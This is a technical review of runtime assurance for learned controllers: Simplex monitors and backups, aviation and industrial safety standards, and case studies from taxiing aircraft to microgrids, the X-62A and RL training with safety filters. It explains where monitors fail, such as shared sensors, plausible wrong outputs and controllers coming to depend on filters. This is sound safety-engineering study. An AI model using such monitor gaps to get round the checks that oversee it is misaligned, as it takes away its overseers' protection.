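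A formal model must be conservative, meaning it includes everything the real software can do, and the analysis must be sound. Suppose a monitor receives a distance that may be wrong by up to 5 metres. A model that allows errors of up to 10 metres is conservative. A proof using it may fail because of errors that cannot happen, but if it succeeds, it covers every real error. A model that allows errors of only up to 2 metres could omit a dangerous case.

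Replacing a test with a proof can also lose some of the test's benefits. At Level A, developers must use tests derived from the requirements to check the effect of every condition in every decision. Rushby finds three purposes in this rule: it makes testing thorough, it forces people to write detailed requirements because vague ones would not produce enough tests, and it exposes code that no requirement calls for. A proof that the monitor raises an alarm in every dangerous state might serve only the first purpose.

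A tool that generates monitors could introduce an error into the software, so it must pass a demanding qualification process before developers can rely on it to replace other checks. If the tool isn't qualified, they have to check each monitor it generates.

### Untrusted functions and NASA's objection

ASTM F3269 applies specifically to runtime assurance. The 2017 edition was for unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended the standard to aircraft in general. Brat and Pai compare the 2021 edition with their own recommendations for NASA. Under the standard, the system safety analysis determines the level of assurance for the runtime assurance components. The monitor must receive checked data, and the backup's output must be ready when the switch selects it. Exactly one controller must be in charge at any time. Designers also have to deal with delays and instability when control passes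 between controllers, such as the repeated switching in NASA's jet-engine simulation.

The standard goes further than DO-178B because it supports the use of functions that have not been through conventional development assurance. Brat and Pai do not accept this. Their recommendations rest on four principles:

1. Runtime assurance must itself be highly trusted.
2. Its assurance must match the risk of the worst effects it is there to prevent.
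3. Its assurance must not be at a lower level than that of the system it observes.
4. Using it does not remove the duty to assure that system.

They defend the fourth principle by arguing that safety is a property of the complete system, and that assuring the monitored part gives further protection against dangerous interactions nobody predicted. They add that ASTM tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor function, and that designers need the usual assurance objectives to find out whether a function is poor.

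If a monitor misses one dangerous malfunction in 10,000, and the function it monitors has one every 100,000 hours, a malfunction gets through about once in a billion hours. If the function has one every ten hours, the same monitor lets one through about every 100,000 hours. A claim about how much safety the monitor provides therefore depends on some evidence about the function.

That evidence need not meet every objective for conventional software. Testers could run the function long enough to measure how often it triggers the monitor, as plant owners do to support a failure rate for a controller. This would show how much the system relies on the monitor, but not whether the monitor can detect failures that did not appear in testing. Brat and Pai acknowledge that machine learning raises assurance problems that runtime assurance leaves unsolved.

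They also recommend that the monitor's accuracy depend on the danger and on the monitored system's function. More false warnings may be tolerable, they say, where the danger is greater. That tolerance seems to have limits when people can disable the monitor, since the F-16 pilots would have switched off a system after one needless pull-up.

### Why the standards seem to work

Airliners are very safe, and Rushby wrote in 2012 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. The two later 737 MAX crashes complicate that record because the MCAS software helped to cause them, although it did what its requirements specified. Whether standards such as DO-178B produced the earlier record is disputed, and the answer affects how much a standard could do for a new technology.

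One explanation is that the prescribed processes work. They draw on decades of experience, and Rushby thinks systems developed this way are very likely to be adequately safe. But standards change slowly, and they may demand too much work on one part of an unusual system and too little on another. The reasons behind their objectives are mostly unwritten, so the gap may go unnoticed.

Rushby would like the argument written down as an assurance case, which is an explicit argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For the autopilot, the main claim would be that it cannot fly the aircraft into the ground. To support that claim, engineers would need to show that the monitor detects every command that could do so, that the disconnection works in time, that no single cause disables both the autopilot's safe behaviour and the monitor, and that the pilots can recover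 from the state in which they receive the aircraft. Tests and proofs could support the first two points. The last requires trials with pilots who do not expect the disconnection. Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise an MCAS failure would have been explicit in such an argument, and a reviewer could have asked for evidence that they would do so with all the alarms sounding.

In a NASA project for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Holloway and Graydon showed that DO-178C contains enough of an argument to reconstruct. They found that the standard relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the system requirements, and that the reasons its evidence supports its conclusions are hard to discern. An approach based on assurance cases looked feasible to them.

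But a written argument can still be unsound. After a British military Nimrod aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless. Rushby accepts that the wider community behind a standard may provide a better check than a few people reviewing a single case.

The sociologist John Downer gives a different explanation in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He argues that no amount of testing and analysis can establish in advance that a complex machine will fail as rarely as airliners do. Manufacturers achieve this reliability by changing their designs slowly and learning from enormous amounts of service experience, including accidents. A new airliner is safe largely because it resembles earlier ones. On this view, certification cannot provide the same assurance for a machine with no such predecessors.

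The statistics of testing support the first part of Downer's argument, since nobody can run a billion-hour test. Rushby also lists the similarity of aircraft and the industry's conservatism among the likely reasons for its success, along with its safety culture and thorough accident investigations. But Rushby expects better arguments and analysis to help as aircraft change, whereas Downer's account gives more reason to avoid large changes.

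Service records are especially weak evidence for monitors. IEC 61508-7 sets criteria for treating software as proven in use, including an unchanged specification, at least a year of service and no safety-related failures. It requires 300 demands to claim a failure probability below 10⁻² per demand with 95% confidence, and 690,000 to claim one below 10⁻⁵ with 99.9% confidence. The standard gives the example of a self-test for hardware faults, which is not proven in use if no hardware fails during the period, however long the test has been running.

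The same applies to the chemical vessel. Its controller fails dangerously about once in 11 years, so a hundred identical plants would take 34 years to produce 300 real demands on their protection systems. Simulated demands can substitute for real ones only if they resemble them. A large fleet can accumulate operating experience faster, but each change to the monitor weakens the evidence gathered before it.

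### Rules for learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not more autonomous ones. Its main idea is learning assurance, in which developers document how they chose the training data, trained the model and tested it on other data, because they can't trace requirements to the model's weights. They also define the conditions in which the system may operate, which a monitor can then check. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this approach into detailed specifications, with accepted ways of complying, and invited comments until February 2026.

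The FAA's July 2024 roadmap sets out principles and plans rather than a means of compliance. It distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which continue to change in service. Engineers can test a learned system and then install the same version. Once a learning system changes, earlier tests may no longer apply, so a monitor would have to protect against behaviour that did not exist when the regulator approved the aircraft.

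A joint committee of SAE and the European standards body EUROCAE is developing a more detailed process standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard was still a draft in 2025.

For industry, ISO and IEC published the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 in January 2024, which offers guidance rather than requirements. It sorts AI technology by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to it, and separately by what it does in the system. A network that carries out a safety function needs much stronger evidence than one prevented by other measures from affecting safety. In 2025, they were drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would contain requirements.

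For SIL 2 and above, an older entry in IEC 61508-3 rates "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended. The entry concerns using AI to correct faults within a safety-related system. It can look like a ban on neural networks, but it does not cover one that runs a chemical plant as an ordinary controller, with a separate protection system to shut the plant down. The standard also did not advise against every use of AI for safety. The only reference its catalogue gives for the safety bag is a 1980s paper called *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*, in which the AI consisted of rules that people had written.

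## Learned controllers under a runtime monitor

A neural network can be the primary controller of a Simplex system, because the safety proof depends only on the monitor, the backup controller and the measurements they use. Researchers have tried this, mostly in simulation, with networks that steer aircraft along runways, regulate voltage or deliver insulin.

### The argument for transfer

Suppose a neural network drives a train towards a signal that the train must not pass. The argument that nobody has to verify the network for this hazard has five premises:

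1. Engineers can write the hazard in terms of measurable quantities. Here these are the train's speed and its distance from the signal.
2. The monitor gets the measurements without the network's help. A wheel sensor and beacons beside the track would do, but a distance that the network estimated from a camera image would not.
3. The backup controller can keep the train safe from every state in which it might take over.
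4. The switch comes in time, even if the network gives the worst possible command until then.
5. No single cause can make the network give a dangerous command and also disable the monitor or the backup.

If all five premises are true, the train stops before the signal whatever the network does. But an engineer who is 99% sure of each premise may have to allow for a 5% chance that at least one is false.

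The conclusion also covers only the specified hazard. A network that brakes so sharply that standing passengers fall over will never pass the signal, so the monitor will not react. The argument also does not show that the network is useful, since a bad one would leave most of the work to the backup. The number of takeovers is therefore worth knowing even when they all succeed.

### Steering along a runway

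*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how engineers at the avionics company Collins Aerospace applied runtime assurance to a taxiing problem set by Boeing. The work was part of Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US military's research agency, DARPA. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the runway centreline, and a controller steered by that estimate.

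Three monitors estimated the same distance by conventional methods. One added up GPS velocity readings, another searched images for the painted line, and the third added up accelerations from inertial sensors. The system used whichever estimate had the highest confidence and could slow or stop the aircraft. The engineers generated the logic for these choices from formal specifications, with a proof that it was correct.

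The order to slow down avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. An aircraft that is heading 5° away from the centreline at 10 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop and drifts 2.2 metres sideways in that distance. At 5 m/s it needs only 6.25 metres and drifts about half a metre, so the network has more time to correct its estimate.

The monitors were only partly independent. The one that searched for the painted line used camera images, as the network did, so glare could mislead both. The other two used GPS and inertial measurements and did not need a camera, but their errors grew with time. A GPS velocity error of 0.1 m/s adds up to 6 metres in a minute, and an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² adds up to 18 metres. The system therefore used the painted line to correct the GPS position, and started the inertial estimate from the better of the other two estimates. If the image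 search mistook a joint in the concrete for the centreline, the error could spread to all three monitors.

The engineers trained the network badly to provoke interventions. They trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, or only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no takeover rate, and a rate for a deliberately bad network would be of little use in judging a good one. He asks whether engineers can always define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network.

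NASA and Boeing researchers studied a similar system in the X-Plane flight simulator. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu (2022) used R2U2 to check it against temporal rules. One rule raises an alarm if a large heading error persists for more than ten seconds. At 5 m/s, an aircraft heading 10° off course would drift nearly 9 metres sideways in that time, so whether the alarm comes soon enough depends on the aircraft's speed and the runway's width.

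Another of their rules limits the distance that the network itself reports. If the aircraft is 12 metres from the centreline but an insect on the lens makes the network report 2 metres, the rule is still satisfied because 2 metres is within the limit. Such a rule can catch absurd outputs but not plausible wrong ones. R2U2 can also receive data from redundant sensors, which would give it an independent measurement.

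The researchers started the simulated aircraft at various positions and angles and counted a run as successful if it stayed within a chosen distance of the centreline. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, and about half did with a limit of 40 feet. A monitor enforcing the 40-foot limit would therefore have had to intervene in about half of these runs, many of which began well away from the centreline.

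A later version, described in He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), gave the monitor two networks to choose from. One was slightly biased on one side of the centreline, and the other made larger errors far out on the opposite side. If the active network performs badly, the monitor tries the other before switching to the verified fallback. This could preserve performance, but safety still depends on the monitor and the fallback, because nobody has verified either network.

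Each simulated run took about three minutes, so it would take nearly ten days to complete the 4,600 failure-free runs needed to show that the system fails less than once in a thousand runs. The result would apply only to the simulator.

### A rover and an artificial pancreas

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) proposed the *Neural Simplex Architecture*, which extends Simplex with a rule for returning control to the network and further training for the network while the backup controls the system. They trained the networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward.

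Their main example was a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. Its top speed was 0.8 m/s and it could brake at 1.6 m/s², so it needed up to 0.8²/(2 × 1.6) = 0.2 metres to stop. The backup had to stop it at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and the researchers added 0.01 metres for the gaps between its distance sensors. At full speed, the decision logic therefore switched to the backup if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It returned control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away, which prevented rapid switching.

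The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, or 4.6%. It was in control for an average of about 156 steps in each of those runs, or nearly 16 seconds, so a takeover was a considerable interruption. Meanwhile the network kept proposing commands. The system simulated what each would have done, penalised the dangerous ones and retrained the network. The researchers then tested successive versions of the network without any backup, from the same 1,000 starting points:

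| Retraining updates | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs out of time | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| About 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Retraining made the network much safer, though for a while it also ran out of time more often. Even the best version would have needed the backup in eight of 1,000 runs. The transfer argument still holds if the network is retrained in service, because none of its premises concerns the network's weights.

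The simulation met the premises partly because of what it assumed. Both controllers had complete information about the rover's state, and Phan and colleagues warn that reconstructing missing information is prone to error. The simulated obstacles were all at least half a metre across, too wide to fit into a gap between two sensors. The decision logic would not detect a post thin enough to fit.

The same researchers simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a diabetic patient. Too much insulin makes blood glucose fall dangerously low, and the pump cannot take insulin back. The backup can only switch the pump off, so it has to act before the pump delivers an excess dose. The decision logic therefore simulates the patient's response to each proposed dose.

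The researchers deliberately undertrained the first network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs but, after retraining, in none of the remaining 9,600. These runs used a simple mathematical model of the patient. If a real patient reacts more strongly to insulin than the model predicts, that same error may lead the network to give too much and the decision logic to approve it. The backup protects only against low glucose. Switching off the pump can push glucose above the researchers' target range of 4 to 11 millimoles per litre.

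*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2022) replaces the advance proof of the backup controller with checks during operation, so the backup can also be a neural network. In a case study with groups of F-16s, neural networks provably avoided collisions even though they sometimes produced unsafe commands.

### Deriving the switching rule for a power network

A microgrid is a local electricity network that can run with or without the main grid. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to control the voltage from a set of solar panels. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The backup was a conventional controller of a kind power engineers already use.

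The researchers first found a barrier certificate for the backup, a function h that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot fall below zero while the backup is in control. A program then derived the switching rule from h. At each step, the monitor predicts h one step ahead under the network's command, subtracts the largest possible prediction error, and switches to the backup if the result is zero or less.

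For example, suppose h is 0.5 and is falling at 100 per second. One step lasts 3.2 milliseconds, so the predicted value is 0.5 − 100 × 0.0032 = 0.18. If the prediction could be wrong by up to 0.05, h will still be at least 0.13, and the network keeps control. If h were falling at 150 per second, the predicted value would be 0.02 and the lower bound −0.03, so the backup would take over. The backup also takes over if any quantity could leave the range where the error bound is valid during the next step.

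To test whether the rule switched too early, the researchers replaced the network with a controller that steadily raised the voltage. Over 100 runs, the backup took over after 127.4 steps on average, about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have passed its limit at 130.2 steps.

With the trained network, the backup never took over in 100 ordinary runs for each of three arrangements of the microgrid. No performance was therefore lost to switching, and the network brought the voltage close to its target about 30% faster than the backup did:

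| Power sources | Neural network | Conventional backup |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, connected to the main grid | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms |
| Solar and diesel, separate from the grid | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms |
| Solar, diesel and battery, separate from the grid | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms |

With no takeovers in 100 runs, the true takeover rate in each arrangement could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The researchers therefore searched 100,000 starting states for small changes that would make the network give a dangerous command. They found eight, six and five such cases in the three arrangements. All of these cases led to violations when the network worked alone, and the backup prevented every violation.

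The microgrid existed only in a detailed real-time simulator, and the switching rule came from a simpler mathematical model. While the backup controller was running, voltages in the simulator and the model differed by at most 0.21%. This is less than the 0.46% by which the voltage was, on average, short of its limit at switching, but the proof does not account for the difference between simulator and model. Damare and colleagues left noise and other uncertainty for later work.

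The network ran on a computer off campus, and its replies took 4.34 milliseconds to arrive, longer than one control step. The decision logic ran inside the simulator and checked each command as it arrived, so the delay should have affected the network's performance but not the protection.

### Collision avoidance with a table of corrections

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers scored each possible manoeuvre in each situation in advance and stored the scores in tables. The aircraft follows the manoeuvre with the highest score. The tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a version in which 45 neural networks approximate the tables in about 3 megabytes. The neural network version also alerts the aircraft earlier, but nobody had proved that it prevents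 collisions.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) introduced simplified open-source versions, one for turning and one for climbing or descending, and verified both by calculating which situations they could lead to. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes a failure in the networks of an early ACAS Xu prototype. An aircraft has already cleared the path of a much faster one when, with the two still about 16 km apart, the network advises a turn that takes it back into the other's path, causing a near-collision that would not have happened without the advice.

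A backup can correct such a network if engineers know where it is wrong. The networks have only a few numerical inputs, so a computer can check each network against every entry in the original table. Suppose a table has 1,000 entries and the network reproduces 970. The engineers store the other 30 in a small table. The system checks this table first and uses the network's advice only if the current situation isn't listed. Engineers don't have to predict a recoverable region, because the system replaces the network's known errors before acting.

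*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on the open-source systems. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes and reproduced at least 97% of the original table's entries. Together, the network and its corrections were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for turning and more than ten times smaller than the table for climbing and descending. The corrections cover at most 3% of the entries, but they could be needed in more than 3% of real encounters if the network's errors fall in common situations.

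The guarantee applies only to the points in the table. If the table has entries for distances of 1,000 and 2,000 feet, the guarantee does not cover 1,500 feet unless the system rounds the distance first. An earlier study divided the situations into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check the network throughout each one, including between the table's points. But it covered only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time until the aircraft would come closest. Christensen and colleagues covered all the values of that time in the table, but left the gaps between points unchecked.

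The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in this study, and the method has not yet been shown to work at that scale. It also guarantees only agreement with the table, not that the table's advice is right. The method is infeasible for a network that takes images, because even a 100 by 100 pixel greyscale image with 256 shades per pixel has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions.

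### Real machines on a shared chip

In September 2025, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues in Pisa reported tests on physical equipment in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. They ran a neural network and its safety monitor on the same chip, separated by a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated parts. The network ran under Linux in one part, and the monitor and backup ran in the other, which had no internet connection.

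Their first machine was a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm. The monitor calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds of the arm and pendulum. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when the index fell below 0.1. When somebody pushed the pendulum, it began to lose its balance under the network's control. The backup steadied it, and the network resumed control.

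The system had 4 milliseconds for each command, and the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips to the network took 3.976 milliseconds, so the monitor also checked for late replies. To save time, the researchers did not calculate where the next command would take the pendulum. A single bad command could therefore, in principle, have moved it from a safe state to an unrecoverable one before the next check. They relied on the cautious estimate of the recoverable region and never saw this happen, but without the prediction they had no proof that the switch would always come in time.

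The other machine was a rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. Its monitor used LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser, and lowered the speed limit as obstacles came nearer, down to a complete stop. The rover completed a normal run without a safety stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. Nesti and colleagues describe individual runs like these but give no takeover rate.

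The network steered by distances from the same LiDAR as the monitor, so a fault in that sensor could have misled both. The monitor's side limits also relied on an assumption about the network, even though the network was not supposed to be trusted. The researchers tested the frontal limits at close to the rover's top speed of 3 m/s, but kept the side limits small because the corridor was only two metres wide and larger ones would have caused many needless stops. They judged the small limits sufficient because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. They then doubled its commands in a simulated attack. In that single, encouraging run, the rover swerved more and the monitor had to slow it in the turns, but it reached the end without a stop.

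Independent measurements become harder to find as networks do more of the work. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for machines that use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. They would let these models build an explicit description of the surroundings but not control the machine directly, and would put a Simplex system underneath. They acknowledge that errors in perception carry over into the description. A monitor that relies only on that description therefore still depends on the learned component for its measurements, even if its switching rule is sound.

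### The X-62A in flight

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test flight-control software. DARPA used it in Air Combat Evolution, a programme on close-range air combat. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) recounts that a learned agent beat an expert human pilot in a 2020 contest, and that developers later loaded an agent into the X-62A, which flew several missions against simulated opponents. A team has since trained another kind of network for live autonomous flight within six months, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whereas training for the DARPA programme could take years. These flights are evidence that learned agents can control a fighter, but they do not measure how well a runtime monitor catches an agent's mistakes.

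*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a monitor on the same aircraft, with a human pilot. Like the F-16's ground collision system, the monitor continually predicts the path of a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. It then finds the smallest margin to any limit along that path.

Instead of switching, the system blends the two commands. A number λ rises from 0 to 1 as the predicted margin shrinks, and the aircraft receives

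(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

Suppose the aircraft must stay above 10,000 feet. If the pilot is diving but the backup manoeuvre would level out at 13,000 feet, the system can leave λ at 0. If the manoeuvre would level out only just above the limit, λ has to be close to 1. Between these cases, λ might be 0.25, so if the pilot commands 1 g and the backup commands 4 g, the aircraft pulls 1.75 g. The pilot therefore has full control away from the limit and still keeps some near it.

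The researchers carried out 14 tests in five flights. They set limits on load factor, minimum and maximum altitude, and the area in which the aircraft could fly, and combined some of these limits. In some tests the pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed within them every time. As far as Singletary and colleagues know, this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

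The flights suited the transfer argument well because ordinary instruments measure altitude, position and load factor without any learned component. But fourteen successes are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if the tests had been a random sample of dangerous situations, a system that fails in about 19% of such situations would have a 5% chance of passing all fourteen. A pilot who tries to break the limits is a demanding substitute for a faulty network, but a network could change its commands faster than a person can move the stick, and the flights did not test that.

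## Where the method runs short: perception, training with a safety filter, and language-model agents

The X-62A's monitor got everything it needed from ordinary instruments, but no instrument measures whether the object ahead of a car is a pedestrian. People differ in height, clothing and posture, and some push prams or carry boxes. Engineers use a neural network because nobody has a formula that separates images of people from other images. A monitor that detected every missed pedestrian would also have to recognise pedestrians, so it would probably need a neural network too, and nobody could verify that one either.

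Runtime monitoring assumes that the monitor can measure the hazard without the network, and this assumption fails for perception. A controller trained with a monitor in place may come to rely on it. A language-model agent can take so many kinds of action that engineers may be unable to define the hazard or find a safe state.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can monitor the network's input instead of its answer. A network tends to be less reliable on images unlike its training data, so a detector scores each image for unfamiliarity and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The score may come from the network's own confidence, although networks can be confident and wrong. Another method trains several networks from different random starting points and measures how much they disagree. A third compares the values an image produces inside the network with those the training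 images produced.

Suppose a detector misses 5% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. A camera that takes ten images a second would cause a false alarm about every ten seconds on an ordinary road. Requiring five alarms in a row, as designers of flight computers do, may not help much because successive images are nearly identical, so a shadow that triggers one false alarm may well trigger the next four. For the same reason, a detector that misses a strange object once may keep missing it until the car reaches it.

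The miss rate also depends on which unfamiliar images the testers chose. A detector for street scenes might flag almost every photograph of a kitchen as unfamiliar but miss a pedestrian half hidden by fog. Such a detector is harder to test than a shutdown valve, because its testers have to collect examples of things nobody expected, while the valve's task is known in advance.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss the errors a network makes on ordinary images, and it would flag some unfamiliar images that the network gets right. Changing a single pixel can drastically alter a network's output, and a detector may not flag the changed image as unfamiliar. Agreement among several networks is also weak evidence that they are right if they learned from the same data, because they may share mistakes, as the students' programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

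Detectors are still useful for deciding when to slow down or ask for help. Zheng and colleagues want perception components to report "unknown", along with their evidence and the conditions under which their answers are reliable. The car then needs a safe response to "unknown". Even so, its designers can't promise that the network will report every doubtful case.

### Proving only that something is there

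*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) builds on an earlier design called Perception Simplex. Lui Sha, who developed the original Simplex, is one of the researchers. In Perception Simplex, a neural network drives the car, while a separate safety layer uses LiDAR and a conventional geometric algorithm to detect obstacles without identifying what they are. If the network has missed an obstacle that matters, the safety layer brakes the car to a stop.

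Engineers can analyse the geometric algorithm in a way they cannot analyse the network. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 metres. The algorithm will then detect an obstacle one metre high within 40 metres, and one half a metre high within 15 metres.

This range sets a maximum safe speed. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 0.5v + v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v. Its maximum safe speed is therefore about 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) if it must stop within 40 metres, but only 10 m/s (36 km/h) if it must stop within 15 metres. The designers have to decide how small an obstacle the guarantee should cover, and a car that must stop for a small child has to drive more slowly.

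The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still, though it also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, which makes it useful on motorways. It does not cover a child who runs into the road from the side, and Bansal and colleagues treat crossing traffic as an open problem.

Perception Simplex also stops the car too often. Its safety layer has no information about where the lanes are, so it may brake for a parked car beside the road. Synergistic Simplex reduces this problem by giving the safety layer the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The safety layer then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores those further to the side.

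In runtime assurance, the monitor normally may not use the learned component's output. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the learned function neither feeds into the function that the monitor guards nor depends on it. In their design, lane detection and obstacle detection meet this condition because neither uses the other's result. A network that cleaned up the sensor data before obstacle detection would not meet it, because if the network erased an obstacle, both the main detector and a monitor using the same cleaned data could miss it.

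The condition preserves the guarantee when only obstacle detection fails, but the car is less well protected if lane detection fails too. Suppose a lane error has a 20% chance of causing a dangerous driving decision by itself and a 40% chance of misleading the monitor. A missed obstacle has a 50% chance of causing a dangerous decision if the monitor does not help. If both detectors fail, the probability of a dangerous decision is 60% without a monitor, 20% with Perception Simplex and 36% with Synergistic Simplex.

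Perception Simplex would stop for an obstacle in the car's lane whatever the lane detector reported, while Synergistic Simplex might place the obstacle in the next lane and only release the throttle. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes, but this difference makes the comparison too generous. The two detectors also have more in common than the condition suggests, because in the experiments both outputs came from one network using the same camera and LiDAR data. Glare or a fault in a shared part of the network could therefore affect both.

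The researchers tested the designs in a driving simulator, in clear weather and without other traffic. They made the network miss a parked obstacle by replaying the commands it had given on an empty road.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
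| Synergistic Simplex with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few to establish a low collision rate, so the safety claim depends on the geometry and its assumptions. The runs do show how much the lane information helped. Synergistic Simplex took about 15 seconds on the routes it completed, compared with 10.5 seconds for the network alone.

When the safety layer in Synergistic Simplex rejects a command, it can also report the obstacle to the driving software, which can then propose another path. The safety layer checks the new path and stops the car if that one is unsafe too. The main simulator's network could not accept such reports, so the researchers tested this part separately with another planner. The car completed 29 of 39 runs in which the planner had started a lane change early enough.

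### Learning with a safety filter

A safety filter checks each command before the machine carries it out and replaces the dangerous ones. Engineers who train a controller by reinforcement learning may want a filter from the start, because some of the actions the controller tries would wreck a real machine. But a controller that never experiences the results of its mistakes may not learn to avoid making them.

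In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this by training 880 controllers and running them with and without a filter. In one of three simulated tasks, the controller had to keep a pendulum within one radian (57°) of upright. In the other two, it had to steer a small spacecraft to a docking area around another spacecraft, in two or three dimensions. The craft started 100 to 150 metres away, and its speed limit fell as it approached, from about 0.5 m/s at 150 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres.

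They compared five ways of training:

- no filter and no penalty for breaking the safety limits
- no filter, but a penalty for breaking the limits
- a filter, with no penalty when it intervened
- a filter, with a penalty when it intervened
- a filter, with the controller learning from the corrected command as if it had chosen that command itself.

The researchers trained ten controllers for each combination of task, filter and method, because chance has a large effect on reinforcement learning. They ran each finished controller 100 times. The table gives the results for one learning algorithm, PPO, and a filter that simulated the backup manoeuvre before each command:

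| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk that the controller will come to depend on it. In two-dimensional docking, some but not all of the ten controllers became dependent, although they differed only in their random starting numbers. A penalty made dependence less likely.

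Controllers that learned from corrected commands showed the clearest dependence on the filter. In a pendulum task, they kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps of every run with the filter, which intervened about 28 times per run. Without the filter, they kept it up for an average of 65 steps.

The success rate can also hide a controller's dependence on the filter, because it measures only whether the spacecraft docked. Controllers trained without a penalty, but with a filter based on a region calculated in advance, docked in 85% of two-dimensional runs with the filter on and 83% with it off. With it off, however, they broke a speed limit in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Controllers trained with neither a filter nor a penalty also broke a limit in about half of their steps, since nothing in the reward discouraged speeding, so the filter was not the only cause. Controllers trained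 with both the filter and a penalty broke a limit about once per run.

This matters even if the filter stays on. The filter intervened about 242 times per run for controllers trained without a penalty and about once per run for those trained with one. If the filter failed on one intervention in 10,000, and the failures were unrelated, it would fail about once in 41 runs for the first group and once in 9,200 for the second. A controller that depends on the filter is also least able to cope when the filter fails, so the two no longer provide separate layers of protection.

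Hamilton and colleagues found that using a penalty alone was consistently among the best ways to train a controller that would later run without a filter. If the machine had to be safe during training, the best choice was a filter with a penalty. These conclusions rest mainly on results with PPO. Controllers trained with SAC, the other algorithm, rarely docked the spacecraft, partly because the rewards had been designed for PPO.

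### Keeping the filter on

Later researchers mostly accept that the controller depends on the filter, and require the filter to stay on. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, point out that a controller trained without a filter can perform badly when engineers add one. It may repeatedly propose a command that the filter rejects, which makes the machine jerk back and forth. In simulation and on a small drone, training with the filter reduced this problem and improved performance.

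They also penalise the controller in proportion to the square of the correction. If the controller commands 0.9 and the filter reduces this to 0.8, the penalty is 0.01 times a chosen weight. If the filter reduces it to 0.6, the penalty is nine times as large. The controller therefore learns how unsafe a command was. The researchers warn that the result depends on the weight and does not guarantee that the controller's own commands will be safe.

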